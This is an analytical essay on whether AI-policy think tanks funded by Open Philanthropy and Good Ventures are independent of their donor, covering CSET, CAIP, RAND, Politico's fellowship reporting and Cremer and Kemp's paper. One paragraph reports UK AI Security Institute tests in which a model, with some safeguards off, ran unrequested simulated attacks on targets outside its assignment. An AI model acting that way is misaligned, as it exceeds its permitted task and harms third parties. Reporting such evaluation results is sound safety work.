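A center can lose trust when people learn why its donor paid for it. Senator Cruz's complaint about Moskovitz and Jacobin's article about CSET both react partly to a donor whose reasons for funding the centers differ from the ones the centers give publicly. The donor had published its reasons, but an official who has read only CSET's reports could still feel misled on hearing them from CSET's opponents.

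Candor doesn't fully protect a group from suspicion about its funders. A government relations specialist, commenting on Green-Lowe's appeal for money, thought critics had succeeded in tying advocacy groups to their funders, and suggested that articles such as Politico's might have made high-profile donors nervous about federal policy work. Green-Lowe recalled that journalists had once treated the movement as a naive or corrupt project of billionaires. He believed CAIP had changed this by getting to know reporters and answering their questions, and he now saw more articles about the policies and fewer about the money. Another commenter warned that people who gain access to influential people by staying quiet will be ignored when they finally speak.

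Avoiding talk of extinction also leaves officials uninformed. Green-Lowe was startled by how many congressional staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks, or had never heard a simple version of the argument. Congress spent much of two years on two reports about AI, and he found the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes, both dismissing the risk for lack of rigorous evidence. It was never CSET's job to teach officials about extinction, but its donor had hoped they would take accidents seriously, and many of the people who help write laws had apparently not heard of the worst ones.

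The risk that should worry a donor most is that the work ends up serving the argument a center adopted to be taken seriously. CAIP argued that its safety bill would widen America's lead over China, because stricter security at data centers would make technology harder to steal. This may well be true, but an official who supports the bill for that reason has good cause to remove the parts that slow American companies down. When an interviewer asked J.D. Vance whether the government could pause AI that was getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares was encouraged that Vance was at least considering the question. Vance's answer also shows how someone who has learned to think about AI as a race will respond when asked about safety.

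Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still studies the dangers that worry donors. In September 2026 it reported on tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. This behavior is close to the accident Karnofsky described in 2016, and the institute studied it as a security problem. In this case, the language of security seems to have hurt research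 on bias more than research on loss of control.

### Does the reason still hold in late 2026?

In 2019 a think tank that talked about superintelligence might reasonably have expected officials to stop listening, but that is much less likely now. On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*). Two days later the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Then President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and in October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*).

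But officials can use the word "superintelligence" without accepting the warning. A government may see superintelligence mainly as something to reach before its rivals do. On the day he signed the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. The accord is voluntary and asks companies for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. This is roughly CAIP's audit proposal without the legal duty or the government's power to block a release. A center could start using the word, write about how America can reach superintelligence first, and do no more work on the risk its donor fears than it did before.

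Some reasons for caution don't depend on whether the subject sounds strange. A think tank that needs support from both parties in Congress has to consider how a warning about extinction will sound after the president has promised not to slow AI down. Muehlhauser would still be uncertain how anyone could know the outcome, even if every official were willing to listen. The change is also only weeks old, while a research report can take a year.

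Still, heads of companies and governments now discuss superintelligence in public, which makes it easier to tell whether a center's staff avoid the subject to protect their reputations or because they disagree about the risk. If they were protecting their reputations, they should now begin to write about loss of control. CSET's 2025 workshop on automated AI research came before this change, so fear of ridicule had not kept CSET away from the subject entirely. If most of CSET's reports in 2027 still leave out extinction, the more likely explanation will be that most of its staff don't expect it.

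## Does an agenda unlike the donor's show that a center is independent?

In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser posted a list of corrections to claims in effective altruist circles about Open Philanthropy's grants. He wrote that it was "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with the donor, even substantially. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

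If he is right, nobody should assume that a center shares its donor's fears. But a center can hold different views and work on different subjects without being free to go against its donor's wishes, and that freedom is what people usually mean when they call a research center independent.

### What a different agenda can show

An agenda unlike the donor's doesn't show that a center is independent, because the donor may have wanted that agenda. A restaurant owner who dislikes fish might hire a fish cook because the customers want fish. The menu would then differ from the owner's taste, whether or not the cook could defy the owner. Open Philanthropy was in a similar position when it paid security specialists to run CSET.

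Grantees may also disagree with their donor only where it is safe. A think tank could publish on chips and immigration for years without reaching a conclusion that bothered its donor, and outsiders couldn't tell from that record whether its staff would dare to publish one.

A different agenda should only slightly raise a reader's confidence that a center is independent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Here, a center is independent if it would publish a conclusion its donor disliked. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the chance of this is 50%. Suppose also that 80% of independent centers with this kind of donor work on other subjects, and that 70% of dependent ones do too, because the donor is happy to fund that work. Learning that a center works on other subjects then raises the chance that it is independent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%.

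Suppose that 20% of independent centers publicly criticize their donor and keep their funding, and that only 2% of dependent ones do. If a center does this, the chance that it is independent rises from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 45%, because most independent centers never have a reason to criticize their donor. So the lack of public quarrels between Open Philanthropy and its centers is weak evidence of dependence too.

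Muehlhauser's figure of "hundreds" is better evidence of independence than a list of research subjects, because it concerns people's views. But he linked to only one example. He was also counting people rather than centers, and some of those people may have had small individual grants. He did not say how many had publicly attacked the donor's premises and then received more money.

He added that Open Philanthropy turns down the vast majority of opportunities, for many reasons, and that most guesses he had seen about its reasons were wrong. This is probably true of any large funder, and it means that a critic whose application fails cannot tell retaliation from an ordinary refusal.

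Open Philanthropy has sometimes paid for work that challenges its views. In March 2023 it launched a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and it received 135 entries. When it announced the winners, it gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for challenging its worldview with a report on a forecasting tournament about existential risk, which Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded.

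One person argued that the contest would be more credible with judges who represented the wider field of AI. An organizer agreed that groupthink was a worry. He expected most entries to come from people who already shared the donor's basic outlook, and he admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. A donor that sincerely wants criticism may therefore still mostly reward the kind it already understands.

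### Better evidence of independence

The clearest evidence of independence would be a center that criticized its donor in print and then had its grant renewed. None of the three main centers is an obvious example. CSET's Helen Toner has rejected the idea of a race with China, while the donor's leaders want democracies to keep their lead in AI. But the last CSET award that Open Philanthropy lists dates from 2021, so CSET has not yet had a grant renewed since her recent statements. Stuart Russell disagrees with the donor's newer grantees over method, and his center's grant may come up for renewal soon.

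Muehlhauser pointed out that several grantees regularly criticize the leading AI companies, though he thought such criticism was too rare. A colleague collected examples for him, but two came from writers at a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Criticism of AI companies is a poor test of a center's independence when the donor's own staff want more of it. Muehlhauser himself wrote that these companies were creating enormous risks to humanity.

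An agenda unlike the donor's was slightly better evidence of independence while Dustin Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic, because a grantee who criticized that company was criticizing one of the donor's investments. Moskovitz moved the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner.

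A donor can also protect a center's independence by promising not to review drafts, choose staff or veto subjects, and general support gives some of the same protection. But such a promise lasts only as long as the grant, and the staff know that even a donor that never interferes can decline to renew it.

By this standard, CHAI, which had five-year grants, has been safer than GovAI, which needed new general support every year from 2023 to 2025. That may matter less at GovAI, because its leaders share the donor's worry and have fewer reasons to disagree with the donor.

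Several donors of similar size would help more, because a center could then survive losing any one of them. One way to measure this is to square each donor's share of the money, add the squares, and divide 1 by the total. Four equal donors give 4, and a single donor gives 1. Up to 2023, Open Philanthropy had supplied between 82% and 95% of CSET's money. If the other twelve donors gave equal amounts, the result for CSET is between 1.1 and 1.5.

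CSET's 2025 donor list no longer includes Open Philanthropy. A center that loses a donor can become independent of it and still be at risk from a smaller budget.

Counting donors can also overstate a center's independence if the donors all take the same advice. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than twenty other philanthropists on catastrophic risks and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them in the previous year. Some of that money went to groups that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. He added that these philanthropists decline most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. A center with five such donors depends less on one organization's judgment than a center with a single donor, but more than a center whose five donors don't share an adviser.

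University colleagues and journal reviewers can also limit donors' influence. CHAI sends most of its work to mainstream computing conferences, where reviewers have no reason to consider Open Philanthropy's views. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who worry about existential risk have otherwise built their own intellectual ecosystem, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

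Academic computing has powerful patrons too. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who think "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer scientists can publish. If they are right, conference reviewers could protect CHAI from its donor while making it harder to publish criticism of the AI industry.

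### Cremer and Kemp's warning

The best-known complaint about pressure from donors concerns scholars who study existential risk itself. In late 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper arguing that the field lacked a rigorous and safe methodology. They thought its dominant approach mixed moral values into the analysis of risk and too easily dismissed the option of stopping dangerous technologies. Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer, 2021).

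By her account, the published text was version 28. More than twenty people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they expected them to be skeptical. Many reviewers argued carefully and improved the paper. Others tried to stop it, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Senior scholars privately told the pair that anyone who criticized central figures in effective altruism might lose the chance of funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

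Cremer and Kemp did not claim that any funder had threatened them. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," Cremer wrote. She thought the fear did harm either way, since a field where people hold back criticism is neither free nor fair. Several people thanked the pair privately and said they would not have dared to write the paper.

Funders answered within the same discussion:

- The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, apologized for what they had gone through and offered to help pay for serious criticism of the movement's ideas.
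- A grantmaker named Nick said that such a paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any decision he made.
- Someone speaking for Open Philanthropy was glad that the paper had come out, and said that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".
- The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker in the movement, said it was interested in funding critiques.

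Breaking these public promises openly would have been embarrassing. But a scholar can hold back without any threat from a donor, just by guessing how the donor would react. If she thinks a paper has a one in twenty chance of costing her a $1 million grant, its expected cost to her is $50,000, and the paper itself pays nothing. A donor can lower her estimate of that chance by promising not to retaliate, and lower it further by publicly funding critics.

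Other commenters were less sympathetic to the paper. One found it too broad and often poorly argued, and asked whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. This commenter agreed that it would be terrible if people lost their careers for criticizing a dominant view, but thought that bad criticism ought to cost them money. The commenter conceded that it is hard to tell wrong criticism from merely unwelcome criticism when you hold the view under attack.

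That led to an argument about what a donor may fairly require. One side thought funding should never depend on agreeing with the funder's views. Someone replied that an animal rights funder can surely prefer people who care about animals. The answer was that funders usually keep judging the work after checking that a researcher shares their premise, and can end up rewarding people who draw the funder's own conclusions from it. The animal rights funder might start by requiring concern for animals and end by favoring researchers who think better cages are the right remedy.

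A center's independence seems more at risk when its work is close to the donor's concern. A researcher who estimates the chance of extinction will keep reaching conclusions that Open Philanthropy has strong opinions about, while a CSET analyst who counts Chinese military contracts probably won't. CSET's independence may therefore not have been tested, because its agenda differed from the donor's.

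It is hard to say how common the fear is. In a later forum discussion, one skeptic about AI risk described "massive social pressure" among effective altruists to take the danger seriously. Another person who leans skeptical had felt no strong pressure and thought that people had mostly ignored his arguments. Kemp was still working at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2022, so the paper did not immediately end his career in the field. His case alone cannot show whether fear kept other people from writing similar papers.

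Cremer also wanted structural changes, including breaking up the large funding bodies, paying for critical work and opening up funding decisions. She and Kemp discussed such reforms in an interview with the podcast Critiques of EA (2023). Its hosts linked to a later essay against some of her proposals, whose title sums up the objection, *The EA community does not own its donors' money*. Moskovitz and Tuna can give their fortune to whomever they like. But that freedom is also a reason to doubt that their grantees are secure.

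### What Good Ventures will not fund

In his 2024 post, Muehlhauser said that most people in AI governance were personally left of center, and that work with conservative audiences was therefore especially urgent and neglected. He wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-center projects to "several funders". A reader asked whether it was significant that he had not named Good Ventures among them.

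Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had said it did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center policy advocacy on AI. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, but denied that the foundation avoided anything "even slightly right of center". Good Ventures still paid for plenty of work that involved Republicans. He thought good projects were scarcer than money, because his team had searched for years and found only a few, while other donors had millions of dollars ready, perhaps tens of millions.

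A critic in the same discussion thought this understated the problem. The critic said Open Philanthropy had become a go-between for Good Ventures and other donors, and that the other donors rejected most of what it sent them. If Good Ventures refused a kind of work, founders would have a strong reason not to start it. The critic also thought Open Philanthropy's staff would find it hard to judge fairly any subject on which Good Ventures had strong opinions related to its reputation, because they have to stay on good terms with their main client.

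The two also disagreed about how much of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. The critic estimated about 95% and offered to bet that it was above 90%. Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own team, and the critic allowed that the share might be much lower in AI governance. For example, other donors were giving one project about $20 million a year, and the critic credited Open Philanthropy with half of that. That $10 million is less than 2% of the roughly $600 million a year from Good Ventures.

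Alexander Berger's later figures allow a rough check. He said other donors gave about 15% of the money in 2024. If Open Philanthropy gets half the credit for that money, Good Ventures' share is 85 / (85 + 7.5), or about 92%. So the critic would have won the bet under their own rules, although 95% was too high. In 2025, other donors gave about a fifth of the total, which puts Good Ventures' share at roughly 89% by the same method. Giving Open Philanthropy full credit would lower the shares to 85% and 80%.

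By any of these counts, one couple's preferences mattered a great deal to most grantees, and some of those preferences had little to do with catastrophe. Two groups doing equally useful work on AI risk might fare differently because one suits Good Ventures politically. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave as its reason that conservative groups do better with conservative funders, but the critic had put more weight on reputation.

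This makes independence harder to judge, because a center that wants to protect its funding has to guess what might embarrass its donor as well as do work that reduces risk. The critic thought that publicly criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures could hurt a group's chances of a grant much more than criticizing Open Philanthropy would, but called this a best guess and gave no example. It is therefore roughly as strong as evidence as the warnings that Cremer and Kemp received.

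Other limits may come from donors' strategy. In the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore had written that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public advocacy for a pause because they could lose influence. A donor can agree with a group about the danger and still avoid funding it to protect that influence.

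### The charge that the money spreads the donor's fear

Many journalists and politicians have made the opposite complaint, that the donor's money makes Washington think like the donor. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* lists a series on the influence of Open Philanthropy and related groups, which Politico's Brendan Bordelon began in late 2023. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made a similar case about money and the spread of fear about AI.

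Politico reported in October that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in federal departments, congressional committees and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the story for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a fellow. Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal and had come straight from OpenAI. Critics told Politico that this network was pushing Congress to focus on long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

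The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to pay people who work temporarily in government. Lazzaro also noted that five large technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But the number of fellows measures access, and Lazzaro reported no bill or clause that a fellow had changed.

RAND faced a more specific charge in December 2023, when Politico reported that its staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, especially for the section requiring companies to report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. RAND's spokesman said it had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), he defended this as ordinary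 think-tank work, saying RAND exists to research important subjects and share its findings.

Senator Ted Cruz raised the matter in September 2024 in a letter to Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress shortly before. He asked for documents and for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order. He also pointed to the $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023, and to Matheny's seats on the board of the fellowship program and on the trust that oversees Anthropic.

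The six recommendations are good evidence that RAND influenced the order, though some of the ideas may have been common in Washington by then. They don't show that the donor influenced RAND. Matheny was worried about new technologies long before Open Philanthropy gave RAND money, so the donor had no need to tell him what to write.

Cruz weakened his case by calling Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not own it. Moskovitz did have money in Anthropic at the time, which was a fair reason for suspicion. But Muehlhauser wrote that groups Open Philanthropy had funded regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose.

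The critics also disagree about what the donor wants. Politico's sources feared that the donor would draw attention away from present-day harms. Cruz linked the order to efforts to police misinformation, which is a present-day harm, and saw a plan to censor conservatives. Jacobin accused think tanks with the same ties of promoting hostility to China. All of them inferred that the donor controlled a group because the group's work matched the goals they attributed to the donor. This is as weak as inferring that a group is independent because its work doesn't match those goals, since the donor picks its grantees in both cases.

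*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that doesn't require donor control. It argues that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community grows through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions like the donor's own. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the forums, and end up at an AI company or policy institute with the same beliefs as the people who hired her.

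This fits the careers of Toner and Carrick Flynn, who came to CSET from Open Philanthropy and GovAI. If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a donor's promise not to interfere would do little to make these groups think differently from the donor, because they already agreed with it when it funded them.

Ahmed and colleagues' account fits some centers better than others. According to Toner, most of CSET's staff are not convinced that transformative AI is coming soon, even though the donor supplied most of the center's money for years. Ahmed and colleagues also describe the community's growth after the FTX Future Fund, a foundation tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave it a lot of money in 2022. The fund closed when the exchange went bankrupt, and the community kept going. The money helped it grow, but its members had other reasons to stay.

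Muehlhauser replied to complaints about the donor's power by saying that his teams spend almost no time promoting particular policies. He said most of their AI funding goes to training people and producing basic knowledge, since they are unsure how large the risk is and what would reduce it. This answers the charge that the donor dictates policy, but it is a weaker answer to Ahmed and colleagues, who argue that training people is one of the main ways the community spreads its beliefs.

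The charge was still being made in 2026, when the Washington Examiner used government documents to describe how Open Philanthropy's network had shaped AI policy under Biden. Ben Buchanan, who had moved from CSET to the White House, replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Even if Buchanan took no instructions from Open Philanthropy, it had funded CSET, where he built his reputation on AI policy.
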